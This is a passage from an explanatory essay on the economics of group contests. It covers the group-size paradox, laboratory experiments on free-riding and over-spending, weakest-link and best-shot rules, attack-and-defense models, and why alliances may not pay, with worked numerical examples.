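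A group fighting for survival faces a further difficulty because it usually cannot give a larger share of the prize to members who did more. Private spoils weaken a group that divides them equally, but a group can also use them to reward effort. Without such rewards, a group has to rely on loyalty or punishment. Corchón mentions ostracism as one way to keep discipline but notes that enforcement causes its own problems. *Assessing the impact of costly punishment and group size in collective-risk climate dilemmas* (2016) reports an experiment on shared climate targets, with no opponent, in which larger groups were no more likely to succeed than smaller ones unless punishment was almost certain.

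### When larger groups do worse

Esteban and Ray's cost curve combines two effects of group size, which Kolmar and Rommeswinkel (2011) separate in *Technological Determinants of the Group-Size Paradox*. The first is whether the same total effort achieves more when more people supply it. They compare 10,000 people who demonstrate for ten hours with 100,000 who demonstrate for one. The total hours are the same, but the two crowds may affect the news and the government quite differently. The second is returns to scale, meaning whether a group becomes twice as strong when every member doubles their effort.

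Rising marginal costs affect both free-riding and the strength of larger groups. Suppose the cost of effort is its square. One person who bears a cost of 100 supplies 10 units of effort, while a hundred people who each bear a cost of 1 supply 100 units between them, so spreading the burden makes the group stronger. But if each member bears twice the cost, the group's effort rises by only 41 per cent. These diminishing returns give members less reason to contribute, which worsens free-riding.

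Kolmar and Rommeswinkel show that when group size brings no advantage of its own and returns to scale are constant or diminishing, a new member never improves the group's chances, even if the prize is public. This applies to a coalition that can already use all the resources it needs and gains nothing from spreading the burden. They quote Carl von Clausewitz, who thought that modern war offered no example of an army defeating one twice its size. But he was writing about armies under a single command, where the commander can order every soldier to fight.

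Members' efforts may also complement each other, so that each person's work achieves more when others work too. Cheikbossian and Fayat found that enough complementarity lets the larger group win more often even with linear costs and a private prize. But in their formula, a group becomes stronger just by spreading the same total effort over more people. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel use a version without this advantage, and find that complementarity doesn't benefit the larger group when costs are linear, the prize is public and members value it equally. Cheikbossian and Fayat's result therefore seems to depend heavily on the advantage their formula gives to larger groups.

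The paradox returns more strongly when a task needs a fixed number of people. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) studies a group whose members each decide whether to contribute at a fixed cost, without knowing what the others will do. Everyone benefits if enough members contribute, but contributors lose their money if too few do. Contributing is worthwhile for a member only if the chance that their contribution is decisive is at least as large as the ratio of the cost to the benefit. In a larger group, this chance is smaller at any given level of participation above the critical range, so people participate less. Nöldeke and Peña prove that this fall in participation outweighs the extra numbers.

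In one example, the group succeeds if at least six members contribute, and contributing costs a fifth of what each member gains from success. With seven members, each contributes with a probability of 96 per cent and the group succeeds 97 per cent of the time. With 22 members, each contributes about a quarter of the time and the group succeeds 47 per cent of the time. With 23, nobody contributes and the group always fails. If the cost were below about 17.5 per cent of the benefit, cooperation would not collapse at any group size, but larger groups would still succeed less often.

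These figures describe the best outcome the group can reach if all members behave alike. If the 23 members could name six people to do the job, those six would have reason to contribute, because each would know that the task would fail without their contribution. Naming them could therefore solve the problem without punishment or appeals to loyalty. The model also has no opponent who could respond, and it assumes that everyone knows everyone else's costs. Nöldeke and Peña note that group size can have quite different effects when people know only their own costs.

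The result also depends on fixing the number of people who must contribute. For example, a night watch that needs six volunteers may find none in a whole town. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2023) instead fix the number who can shirk without the task failing. If cooperating is a small enough burden, each person then becomes more likely to cooperate as the group grows. In a blackout that a few lit windows would ruin, for instance, every household has a reason to draw its curtains.

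## What laboratory contests between groups find

In a laboratory, unlike in a war, researchers can see exactly how much each member of a group contributes. Most experiments on group contests follow the same plan. The experimenter assigns students to groups, usually of three to five. Each student receives points, which are worth money at the end, and privately decides how many to give to the group. A computer then picks the winning group by a lottery weighted by each group's total contributions. The winning group's members usually share the prize equally, including those who gave nothing.

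Costs are linear, which is the case in which free-riding should hurt larger groups most. If larger groups still do well, they should do even better when marginal costs rise with effort.

### Three against five and one against four

In *Solving Public Good Problems in Competition Between Equal and Unequal Size Groups*, Rapoport and Bornstein (1989) had 48 groups play one contest each. Some contests were between groups of the same size, and others were between a group of three and a group of five. Each person had to contribute everything or nothing. According to Sheremeta, members of the larger groups contributed less, but the larger groups were still more likely to win.

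In *Public Good Provision in Inter-team Conflicts*, Kugler, Rapoport and Pazy (2010) had teams of three compete against teams of five for a prize of 150 points. Each member could give any amount up to 40 points, and the 96 participants changed teams at random in each of 80 rounds. Half of the participants split the prize equally within their team, and the other half divided it in proportion to what each member had given.

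| How the team shared the prize | Team of three: predicted | Team of three: actual | Team of five: predicted | Team of five: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 7.8 points each | 16.8 | 2.8 points each | 17.4 |
| In proportion to giving | 32.8 points each | 25.0 | 32.8 points each | 31.2 |

With equal sharing, the predictions give the larger team a 38 per cent chance of winning. The actual averages imply about 63 per cent.

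This is weaker evidence against the group-size paradox than it looks. Every point given also paid half a point to each member of the giver's team, including the giver, a detail that Sheremeta's summary leaves out. Giving a point therefore cost only half a point, which is why the predictions are twice what a prize of 150 alone would imply. Each point given returned 2.5 points in total to a team of five but only 1.5 to a team of three, so anyone who cared about their teammates had more reason to give in the larger team. This may be why members of the larger team gave slightly more each, while those in Rapoport and Bornstein's larger team gave less.

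Other experiments put a single player against a group of four, which is closer to a contest between a unified side and a larger divided one. Abbink and colleagues (2010), in *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, and Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2011), in *Rent seeking in groups*, compared this with contests of four against four. In the model of Katz and colleagues, four people give no more in total than one, but in both experiments the group of four gave more and the single player was unlikely to win.

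But unified players sometimes beat groups. Sheremeta cites work by Kugler and Bornstein in which single players who took the role of a whole group usually beat the competing group. Presumably these players did better because they had a group's resources to spend.

Levine and Palfrey tested larger numbers in laboratory elections with between 3 and 51 voters, in which voting cost money. People in larger groups voted less often, but the larger side still won more often. Turnout was lower than predicted in the smallest elections and higher than predicted in those with 27 or 51 voters, so within this range people's willingness to contribute fell more slowly with group size than predicted. In 2015, Sheremeta reported that larger groups had won more often in every experiment on group size.

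### How much people over-spend

Larger groups do better than predicted partly because people give far more than is in their own interest. In the experiments with groups of four, spending was up to five times the predicted level. Near the end of Abbink and colleagues' experiment, after people had had time to learn, the groups' losses were still 2.6 times the predicted level.

In a contest of four against four, each group is predicted to spend a quarter of what one winner receives. Unified groups would each spend four times as much. Groups that spent 2.6 times the predicted amount were spending about two thirds of what unified groups would have spent, so they had overcome much but not all of their free-riding.

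People also work hard for their group when the effort is physical. In a field experiment by Erev and colleagues, people picked oranges in a grove. Groups that competed for a bonus picked 35 per cent more. Their output tended to rise over time, while output tended to fall among people who were paid individually or shared their group's earnings without competing. The extra effort in this experiment was productive, whereas in most contest experiments it only improves the chance of taking the prize from someone else.

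### Error, joy of winning and group loyalty

Some over-spending is probably error. When the predicted contribution is 2.8 points out of a possible 40, people have much more room to give too much than too little. Someone who chose at random would give 20 on average, which is not far from the 17 points Kugler and colleagues observed. When the prediction was 32.8, which left more room to give too little, people gave less than predicted.

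Error could also explain why larger groups win. If everyone gives roughly the same amount because they misunderstand the game, the larger group will give more in total even if its members are no better at cooperating. But the choices of Kugler and colleagues' participants followed patterns. Those who gave a lot in one team size tended to do so in the other, and people gave more after a loss and less after a win.

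Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, reanalysed 30 experiments on contests between individuals and found more over-spending in games that people played only once. This suggests that experience reduces over-spending, but all the one-off games took place in the United States, and two earlier analyses of the same data found no such difference. Experience may reduce over-spending only slowly in groups. Contributions in Kugler and colleagues' main experiment barely changed over 80 rounds. Contributions fell in a second experiment with three teams, but at that rate they would have needed several hundred rounds to reach the predicted level.

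People also seem to enjoy winning for its own sake. In the experiments between individuals, who had no group to be loyal to, median over-spending was 72 per cent. Groups over-spend by even more, so enjoyment of winning can't fully explain their behaviour unless it is stronger in a group. Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023) found that people were more willing to start a fight as part of a group than alone, especially when it was two against one, even though the expected monetary gain was the same. They suggest that fighting in a group is more satisfying.

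The third common explanation is that people care about their own group and want to hurt the other one. Sheremeta finds good evidence for the first motive but less for the second. Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Sheremeta (2025), in *In-Group Versus Out-Group Preferences in Intergroup Conflict*, tested both in contests of three against three. In some sessions they replaced the opponents with the recorded decisions of earlier participants, who had already been paid and so could not gain or lose from the result. In others they replaced the teammates as well. If people over-spend to help their teammates or harm their opponents, they should spend less when there is nobody to help or harm, but overall they spent about the same.

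Chowdhury and colleagues found that when only the teammates were live players, people became more concerned with their own earnings, and those who had given a larger share of the group's effort were less satisfied with the group. A live opponent moderated this. One interpretation is that people compare themselves with their teammates until they have a rival group for comparison.

These results make error a more likely explanation for over-spending among strangers in a laboratory, although people may also enjoy beating a recording. They are much weaker evidence about real communities. Some of these sessions named groups after the painters Klee and Kandinsky, but people are unlikely to feel as loyal to a group formed an hour ago as they do to a nation or a religion.

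### Communication can make a divided group act as one

Zhang (2016), in *Communication in Asymmetric Group Competition over Public Goods*, measured how much a group gains from being able to talk. A group of three competed against a group of five, and each person had one token to keep or contribute. The group with more contributors won 18 tokens, which its members shared equally. If the groups tied, they split the prize. In some sessions, group members could chat for 90 seconds before each round, but their promises were not binding.

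Zhang compared these groups with two kinds of unified side. In one, the members chatted, chose a single contribution unanimously and shared its cost. In the other, one person with three tokens faced one person with five.

| How each side decided | Average tokens given, smaller side | Average tokens given, larger side | Larger side won | Tie | Larger side lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, without chat | 1.9 | 2.8 | 57% | 26% | 18% |
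| Separately, after chat | 1.1 | 3.7 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Jointly | 0.8 | 3.5 | 89% | 3% | 8% |
| One person on each side | 1.2 | 3.5 | 86% | 10% | 4% |

Without chat, 64 per cent of the smaller group's members gave their token, compared with 56 per cent of the larger group's. Chat made the groups behave almost exactly like unified sides. Four contributors guaranteed victory over a group of three, so the larger group's fifth member could keep their token. The larger groups often named the people who would contribute and rotated the job from round to round. This arrangement would also work for Nöldeke and Peña's group of 23.

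Communication strengthened the larger group without making the conflict more wasteful. The two sides together spent about 4.7 tokens per round without chat and 4.8 with it, because smaller groups that expected a well-organised opponent often gave up. Smaller groups contributed nothing in 59 per cent of rounds with chat, compared with 8 per cent without it.

### Why better cooperation can leave both sides worse off

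In a lottery contest, the weaker side has less reason to give up because anything it spends buys some chance of winning. If both sides get better at making their members contribute, their odds may hardly change while their costs rise. Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori found this when they allowed chat within groups whose efforts were added together. Cason and colleagues found the same in groups limited by their lowest individual contribution. When people could choose whether to communicate, they kept doing so even though it lowered their earnings. A group that doesn't communicate while its rival does may do even worse.

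Punishment has an even stronger effect. In some of Abbink and colleagues' sessions, group members could see each other's contributions and then punish one another. Contributions within a group became more equal, and losses reached 8.7 times the predicted level, more than twice what two unified, self-interested groups would have spent. By the same arithmetic, the two groups together lost more than the prize was worth to all the winners combined.

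A group may still need punishment to survive. Sääksvuori and colleagues found that groups whose members could punish each other outperformed groups whose members could not. The waste arises when competing groups all have this advantage, because their gains in strength offset each other.

Proportional rewards also raise effort. When Kugler and colleagues divided the prize according to what people gave, contributions rose by about half in the team of three and by 79 per cent in the team of five. Average earnings rose too, but participants also received a bonus for every point they gave, so that result is hard to apply to ordinary conflicts. Rewarding some members more than others regardless of what they give seems less effective. Ma and Trevisan (2023) found in *An Experiment on Inequality within Groups in Contest* that unequal rewards gave a group only a moderate advantage, and that unequal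 abilities did not help, although their theory predicted that they would.

Leaders can use rewards as well. Heine and Riedl, in *Let's (not) escalate this! Leadership and communication in a group contest*, found that introducing leaders mostly increased spending. Leaders who controlled the prize raised spending partly by giving larger shares to members who had invested more. But leaders can also restrain their groups. In an experiment by Eisenkopf, members tended to follow their leader's recommendation, so leaders who profited from high effort got the most effort and those who profited from low effort got the least. A group that unites behind a leader may therefore serve the leader's interests even when they differ from its own. Members followed more readily when the leader's pay did not depend on the result.

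Communication among allies increases conflict, but Sheremeta reports several experiments in which communication between the competing groups reduced it and could even end it.

### From students to states

Many coalitions of states are about as small as laboratory groups, so the experiments may be more informative about them than about whole populations. Five people can agree in 90 seconds whose turn it is to contribute, but a million people would need an organisation to do this, and someone would have to pay for it. Kugler and colleagues were themselves unsure whether their results would hold for 20 people against 40.

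Zhang's results give some support for modelling a state, which is a large group, as a single player, since groups that had to agree on one decision chose much as individuals did. But the members of those groups had the same interests and faced the same costs, which is rarely true of the people who make a government's decisions or bear the consequences.

The stakes were also small. Kugler and colleagues' participants earned an average of $17 for about two hours, plus $5 for attending. A government that could lose a war has more reason to work out its best strategy, so it may make fewer of the errors that help explain over-spending. But few leaders get 80 rounds of practice. The participants' culture may also matter, and the 30 experiments that Chowdhury and Marini reanalysed came from only five Western countries.

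Most of these experiments give every player the same number of points, so the larger group is also the richer one. Kugler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of wealth. The larger group's success is therefore poor evidence of how a coalition would fare against a small, unified opponent with as many resources as the whole coalition. The groups also stay together until the round ends, so no member can accept a separate peace, which a real opponent could offer to part of a coalition.

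## When the sum, the weakest or the strongest member decides

So far, a group's effort has been the sum of its members' efforts. This suits troops massed on one front, where each soldier adds to the army's firepower regardless of which member sent them, but it doesn't suit every joint task. Economists call the rule that combines members' efforts a group impact function. In 1983, Hirshleifer set out two alternatives to the sum.

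Under the weakest-link rule, the group's effort equals the lowest effort of any member. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2010) traces the term to Hirshleifer's example of an island surrounded by dykes. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so extra height elsewhere does not prevent flooding. Under the best-shot rule, only the highest effort counts. If several allied laboratories are trying to invent the same device, the alliance needs only the best design.

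The dispute over the garden could follow any of these rules. If the council read only the best letter from the tenants, their contest would be best-shot. If it wanted a joint objection in ten parts, each by a different tenant, and judged the whole by its weakest part, the contest would be weakest-link. With linear costs and the same café owner as before, the outcomes would be:

| Rule | Who works | Tenants' total hours | Chance of keeping the garden | Chance if an association decided |
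|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Any split of the work | 1.6 | 20% | 71% |
| Best shot | One tenant | 1.6 | 20% | 71% |
| Weakest link | All ten, equally | 16 | 20% at best | 20% |

Under the first two rules, one tenant's extra hour benefits all ten, so an association would again order much more work. Under the weakest-link rule, improving the objection takes an extra hour from all ten. The association would weigh ten people's hours against ten people's benefits, which gives the same answer as one tenant weighing their own hour against their own benefit. Division therefore doesn't hurt the tenants if they reach the best equilibrium, but their numbers don't help them either.

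### Why nobody free-rides on the weakest link

In *Weakest-link contests with group-specific public good prizes*, Lee (2012) found no free-riding in equilibrium. A tenant who does less than the others lowers the quality of the whole objection, and the others cannot make up for it. Nobody has a reason to do more than the others, since the extra work would achieve nothing.

The members therefore match one another's effort, but they can do so at many levels. If the tenants expect 0.4 hours from each other, nobody gains by doing more or less. The café owner can then cut back to 3.6 hours, and the tenants' chance falls to 10 per cent. If the tenants expect 0.1 hours from each other, their chance falls to 5 per cent. Lee showed that only one equilibrium is coalition-proof, meaning that no group of members would gain by changing their efforts together. In this example, it is the one in which each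 tenant works 1.6 hours.

In a group stuck at a low level of effort, each member wants to contribute more if the others do. Unlike with free-riding, an agreement to do so therefore needs no punishment to enforce it. The members only need a way to reach the agreement and trust each other to keep it.

When members value the prize differently, the one who values it least limits how much the others contribute. A tenant who valued the garden at forty hours would still put in only 1.6 hours if the others put in 1.6. Lee found that in a contest between pairs, the keener member has an incentive to subsidise the other. If there were only two tenants, who valued the garden at forty and ten hours, the keener one would do best to bear about a third of the other's costs, which would raise their chance of winning from 20 to 27 per cent. With three or more lukewarm partners, the keen tenant would not gain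 from subsidising them, because the group's effort would rise only if all of them put in more.

### Why one member does the work in a best-shot contest

In *Top guns may not fire*, Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta (2013) prove that at most one member of each group makes any effort under the best-shot rule. If two members did, the lower effort would achieve nothing, so the member making it would stop.

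There is always an equilibrium in which the keenest members do the work, but sometimes there is also one in which a keen member leaves it to someone less keen. Suppose a tenant who values the garden at ten hours is already working 1.6 hours. Another tenant would take over only if they valued it at more than about 21 hours. Olson described alliances in which small members exploit large ones. Chowdhury and colleagues' result also allows large members to exploit small ones, which gives a strong country a reason to join an alliance.

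These equilibria require members to know who will act. If they don't know, a larger group can be less likely to succeed. Suppose Nöldeke and Peña's group needed only one volunteer, a situation game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma, and the cost of volunteering was still a fifth of what each member gains from success. If all n members volunteer with the same probability, then in equilibrium each member faces a 0.2 chance that all the others stay out, and the chance that nobody volunteers is 0.2^(n/(n−1)). This is 4 per cent with two members and 17 per cent with ten, and it approaches 20 per cent as the group grows.

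*Entry and disclosure in group contests* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2025) models best-shot groups whose members decide whether to take part before they know who else will. If members then learn who has joined their own group and how much each values winning, they can solve the coordination problem. On average, the sum of the groups' best efforts is then higher than the sum of all members' efforts would be without this information.

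### Tasks between the extremes

Many joint tasks depend on more than the weakest member without being a simple sum. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel (2013), in *Contests with group-specific public goods and complementarities in efforts*, represent these with a constant-elasticity rule. One way to write such a rule is

X = ((x1^γ + … + xn^γ)/n)^(1/γ)

where X is the group's effort, x1 to xn are the members' efforts, and a lower γ means that the efforts complement each other more strongly. Suppose one member gives four hours and another gives one. At γ = 1, the group's effort is their average, 2.5, which for a group of fixed size works like the sum. It is 1.6 at γ = −1, and it approaches the minimum, 1, as γ falls without limit. As γ rises without limit, it approaches the maximum, 4, although Kolmar and Rommeswinkel's model covers only the range from the sum to the weakest link.

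The working-paper version, *Group Contests with Complementarities in Efforts* (2010), found that complementarity makes no difference in equilibrium when the groups are the same size and all members value the prize equally. This is consistent with Lee's finding that free-riding disappears at the weakest link, because at the exact minimum one person's cut lowers the group's effort as much as the same cut by everyone. Under a smooth rule, however close to the minimum, a small change by one of ten equal contributors moves the group's effort only a tenth as much as the same change by all ten.

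If the council averaged the ten parts of the objection, the tenants' chance of winning would be about 2 per cent, and it would be the same for any γ below 1. If the council judged the objection by its weakest part alone, the chance could be as high as 20 per cent. Few real tasks depend on the weakest member alone, so the absence of free-riding may not hold in practice.

### An experiment with all three rules

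*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, by Harrison and Hirshleifer, tested the rules in public goods experiments without a rival group. It confirmed the prediction that free-riding is lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. Sheremeta (2011), in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, compared the rules in contests between groups of three, using 108 students at Purdue University. Each round was the usual weighted lottery, and every player had 60 francs, an experimental currency, to keep or contribute. Winning was worth 60 francs to the one "strong" member of each group and 30 to each of the two "weak" members. Participants changed groups and roles at random over 30 rounds.

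The table shows average efforts, with equilibrium predictions in brackets. The best-shot and weakest-link rules have several equilibria, so their predictions are for the one that is best for the group. The last column shows the predicted effort if each group were a unified side that maximised its members' total earnings.

| Rule | Strong member | Each weak member | Group's effort under the rule | Unified group's predicted effort |
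|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 18.9 (15) | 10.8 (0) | 40.5 (15) | 30 |
| Best shot | 15.2 (15) | 4.7 (0) | 19.9 (15) | 30 |
| Weakest link | 7.7 (7.5) | 7.0 (7.5) | 4.8 (7.5) | 10 |

Under the sum rule, theory predicted that weak members would give nothing, but they gave something about 70 per cent of the time. The groups gave even more than theory predicted for unified groups. Under the best-shot rule, weak members gave something only 28 per cent of the time. Sheremeta suggests that the difference in strength helped the groups coordinate, because it made the strong member the obvious person to act. Even so, strong members gave nothing 26 per cent of the time.

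The weakest-link groups came closest to the prediction for individual effort, yet their effective effort was less than half that of a unified group. Members gave similar amounts on average, but nearly half of individual contributions exceeded the lowest one in the group. About a third of everything members gave was above that minimum and so had no effect. There was almost no free-riding, but coordination failure still greatly weakened these groups. Members' efforts became more similar with experience. A low contribution would probably be more likely in a larger group, but Sheremeta did not test this.

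Participants also played contests between two groups that had the same total stake, divided differently among their members. In the first group, winning was worth 90 francs to one member and 15 to each of the others. In the second, it was worth 60 to one member and 30 to each of the others.

| Rule | First group wins: predicted | First group wins: actual |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60% | 41% |
| Best shot | 60% | 56% |
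| Weakest link | 33% | 42% |

Having one very keen member helped a group only under the best-shot rule. The summed-effort model failed here because it leaves out the weak members, who contributed more in the second group.

### When the attacker needs only one success

In some conflicts, the two sides face different rules. A government may have to stop every terrorist attack, while the terrorists need only one to succeed. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, model a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. Both are single players, so any disadvantage for the defender comes from having to hold every front, not from division.

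In the version that Kovenock and colleagues tested, each of n fronts is a separate lottery. If the defender values winning at least n − 1 times as much as the attacker does, it always defends all the fronts equally. If there are four fronts and the defender values winning five times as much as the attacker does, it has an 83 per cent chance of holding each front but only a 48 per cent chance of holding all four.

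If the attacker's prize doubles, the defender gives up without a fight 17 per cent of the time. A partial defence is useless, and a full defence now uses up as much as the defender can expect to gain from it. Clark and Konrad found that when there are many fronts, the defender's expected payoff is zero even if it has an advantage on each one.

Kovenock and colleagues tested this with 96 students, who competed in pairs over four targets. Defenders earned 200 francs for holding all four, and attackers earned 40 or 80 francs for taking at least one. In some sessions a lottery decided each target, and in others the higher spender always won it.

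| Contest at each target | Attacker's prize | Attacker wins: predicted | Attacker wins: actual | Defender's spending relative to attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 40 | 52% | 51% | 4.4 times |
| Lottery | 80 | 74% | 68% | 2.5 times |
| Higher spender wins | 40 | 40% | 33% | 5.5 times |
| Higher spender wins | 80 | 69% | 68% | 2.1 times |

In the first row, defenders spent more than four times as much as attackers and still lost half the time. When the attacker's prize was 80, defenders gave up entirely in 12 per cent of rounds with the lottery and 30 per cent without it. Attackers made more mistakes than defenders, so a better attacker would have been harder to stop. In the lottery sessions, attackers should have attacked all four targets, but did so only 28 per cent of the time and attacked just one almost 45 per cent of the time.

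In *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016) model a contest in which the attacker and the defender are both groups. The attackers follow the best-shot rule and the defenders follow the weakest-link rule. In one of their examples, the attackers are competition authorities and the defenders are firms in a price-fixing cartel, since exposing one firm exposes them all. In equilibrium, only one attacker exerts effort, and all the defenders exert the same effort.

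Suppose winning is worth 100 to everyone. In the best equilibrium for the defenders, each defender and the one active attacker spend 25, and the two sides are equally likely to win. Ten defenders then spend 250 in total, ten times as much as the attackers. Besides having this harder task, the defenders can fail to coordinate. If they expect only 4 from each other, each spends only that much, the active attacker spends 16, and the defenders' chance of winning falls to 20 per cent.

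### Ninety-nine defenders

A large coalition that needs every defender to hold can be likely to fail even when each one is reliable. If 99 independent defenders each hold with probability 99 per cent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99^99, or 37 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance overall, each would have to hold with probability 99.9 per cent. Size helps a coalition that needs only one success. If 99 independent teams each have a 1 per cent chance of making a crucial invention, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent.

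The figure of 37 per cent assumes that the defenders fail independently. If they all hold or fail together, the chance that they all hold is 99 per cent. If no two failures coincide, it is 1 per cent. If half of each defender's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a fault in software they all use, the chance is 60 per cent. Correlated failures make a complete defence more likely as long as each defender's risk stays the same. But shared software may make each defender easier to attack, which could outweigh the benefit.

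Redundancy helps most when it is local. If each of the 99 defenders has an independent backup that also has a 99 per cent chance of holding, the chance that no position falls is 99 per cent. If the 99 backups instead form a complete second line, the chance that at least one line holds everywhere is only 60 per cent. The second line is as likely as the first to fail somewhere, whereas a local backup only has to cover one position.

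When defenders differ in strength, helping the weakest can matter more than strengthening all the others. Suppose 98 of 99 defenders each hold with probability 99.9 per cent and the last holds with probability 50 per cent. The chance that all hold is then 45 per cent. Making the 98 completely secure would raise that chance to only 50 per cent, while bringing the last one up to 99 per cent would raise it to 90 per cent. The stronger members may therefore have good reason to pay for the weakest one's defences, as in Lee's model, provided they can tell which one it is.

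## Allies who expect to fight over the spoils

The members of a winning coalition often have no agreement about how to divide a private prize. Britain and France cooperated on economic matters for most of the First World War. But as victory became certain, they turned into the main competitors for compensation from Germany, according to a history cited in *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013). An ally who expects such a quarrel has less to gain from victory, and so less reason to work for it.

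In simple contest models, two players who ally against a third are no better off than if they had stayed apart, and often worse off. Economists call this the alliance puzzle, because real countries, firms and parties regularly form alliances.

### Two allies against one outsider

Suppose three players compete for a prize worth 1, with linear costs and a decisiveness of m = 1. If they compete separately, each player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, T. For a player spending x, extra effort raises the chance of winning at a rate of (T − x)/T². The player stops adding effort when this rate equals 1, the cost of a unit. All three spend the same amount, so T = 3x, which gives 2x/(9x²) = 1 and x = 2/9. Each player wins a third of the time, so its expected payoff is 1/3 − 2/9 = 1/9.

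Now let two of them form an alliance. Their efforts count together, but each still chooses its own. Let S be the allies' combined effort, C the outsider's effort, and v the value of victory to each ally. The allies stop adding effort when

v × C/(S + C)² = 1

and the outsider stops when

S/(S + C)² = 1.

Together these conditions give S/C = v, so the allies' odds of winning are v to 1. Their combined effort is S = (v/(1 + v))².

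If the allies will split the prize peacefully and equally, v is 1/2. They spend 1/9 between them, the outsider spends 2/9, and the allies win a third of the time. An ally who contributes half of their joint spending nets 1/3 × 1/2 − 1/18 = 1/9, the same as when standing alone. The outsider nets 2/3 − 2/9 = 4/9, four times as much as when all three stand alone.

If the allies will instead fight each other over the prize, each can expect to spend 1/4 in that second contest for an even chance at the prize, which is worth 1. Beating the outsider is therefore worth only 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 to each of them. Together they spend 1/25 against the outsider's 4/25, so they win a fifth of the time. Each ally nets 1/5 × 1/4 − 1/50 = 0.03.

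The table adds the case of a pair that acts as a unified side and splits the prize.

| Arrangement | Chance that the outsider loses | Each of the two nets | Outsider nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three apart | 67% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Unified pair | 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Allies who split peacefully | 33% | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Allies who fight afterwards | 20% | 0.03 | 0.64 |

Free-riding reduces the pair's odds of winning from even to 1 to 2, and the expected quarrel halves them again, to 1 to 4. Even a unified pair gains very little from its alliance, because its members have only one prize to fight for between them, whereas each would fight for the whole prize if they stayed apart.

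Rising costs do not solve the puzzle. Esteban and Sákovics (2002), in *Olson vs. Coase*, assumed quadratic costs and a fight between the allies after victory, and calculated the results for three players of any relative strength. They found cases in which one ally would gain from the alliance, but none in which both would. The outsider always gained. With three equal players, their formulas give the allies a 46 per cent chance of winning, compared with 20 per cent under linear costs. But each ally nets 0.15, less than the 0.22 it would net if all three stayed apart.

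The comparison is somewhat unfair to alliances. In a three-way lottery, whatever two rivals spend against each other also reduces the outsider's chance of winning, whereas in a three-way war, troops fighting one enemy do little damage to the other.

### Ways out of the puzzle

One solution is that limited budgets can make an alliance worthwhile. *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests* (Konishi and Pan, 2021) describes a 2009 model by Kai Konrad and Dan Kovenock in which the highest spender always wins and each player can spend only a limited amount in each contest. Suppose two players can spend 0.2 each and an outsider can spend 0.3. The two can outspend the outsider only by joining forces. The limits also make their later fight over the prize cheaper. Without them, two equal players would together spend, on average, the prize's whole value fighting over it, so beating the outsider would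 gain them nothing. If neither can spend more than 0.2 and the prize is worth 1, each gains 0.3 on average from the fight.

Konishi and Pan's own solution is to assume that allies' efforts complement each other. They measure complementarity by σ, which ranges from 0, where efforts add up, to 1. Players can join or leave any alliance, and the members of the winning alliance fight over the prize. With four players and σ = 3/4, two alliances of two are stable, and everyone nets 0.094 instead of the 0.063 they would get alone. At σ = 1/2, everyone would also be better off in two pairs than alone, but a player who deserted their partner would net 0.25, so the pairs are not stable. When complementarity is very strong, all four join a single alliance. They then have no outside opponent and fight each other for the prize as they would without alliances.

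Two competing alliances can be stable only if σ is between 2/3 and 4/5, and even 2/3 implies a very large advantage from working together. At that value, under the model's formula, two allies who contribute one unit each are four times as strong as one person who contributes two. Some military partnerships may achieve this, such as artillery with spotters who can see the target, but it is a lot to expect of two similar armies.

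Allies can also agree to divide the prize in proportion to what each contributed. As in Nitzan's model, this strengthens the group without making its members better off. The pair win two thirds of the time, but each still nets 1/9.

Boudreau and Sanders (2024), in *Tullock contest alliances with proportional prize-sharing agreements*, therefore also assume that allies lower each other's costs, as air support can do for ground troops. If costs fall by a quarter, allies who split the prize equally win 40 per cent of the time and net 0.14 each. With proportional sharing, they win 80 per cent of the time but net only 0.16 each. Proportional sharing accounts for most of the alliance's strength, but its members gain mostly from the lower costs.

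Something has to enforce such a rule. Boudreau and Sanders suggest a treaty, a superpower friendly to both allies, or a norm of fairness that members respect because they want the alliance to last. They point to NATO, where the larger economies carried a disproportionate share of military spending until 1966. This pattern disappeared while members' benefits roughly matched their spending, and returned in the 2000s, when they no longer did. The history fits their argument, but NATO's strategy and the threats it faced changed over the same period, so fairness may not be the reason.

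The threat of a fight over the spoils can help keep peace among allies. Konishi and Pan mention a model by Konrad and Wolfgang Leininger in which the allies fight the enemy efficiently and their leader then pays the others their share, because the alternative is a wasteful fight among themselves.

### When victory is worth more than the spoils

The puzzle disappears when the prize is public. Each ally then values victory at 1, the pair wins half the time, and each nets 0.375. They would do equally well without a formal alliance, since each benefits from the other's victory anyway. Esteban and Sákovics found that with quadratic costs, too, the loss from allying shrinks to zero as the partners' interests converge.

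An alliance is also much stronger when defeat would harm its members. If each ally would lose an amount L when the outsider wins, victory is worth L plus the ally's share of the spoils. When L is greater than the half of the prize that each ally would receive in a peaceful split, the allies are more likely to win than the outsider. If L is 1, they win 60 per cent of the time if they expect to split the prize and 56 per cent if they expect to fight over it. The difference is small because most of each ally's gain from winning comes from avoiding the loss L, which the allies do not fight over.

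In the three-way lottery, though, the two rivals would be even safer if they stayed apart. With L at 1, the outsider would win only 20 per cent of the time, because each rival would be trying both to avoid defeat and to win the whole prize. The harm from defeat therefore resolves the puzzle only if the effort rivals direct at each other does little to stop the outsider, as in most wars.

The quarrel must also be less dangerous than defeat. If losing the quarrel brings the same loss of 1 as defeat by the outsider, the allies' chance of winning the war falls from 56 to 33 per cent, because they have much less reason to help win it if they expect their partners to destroy them afterwards.

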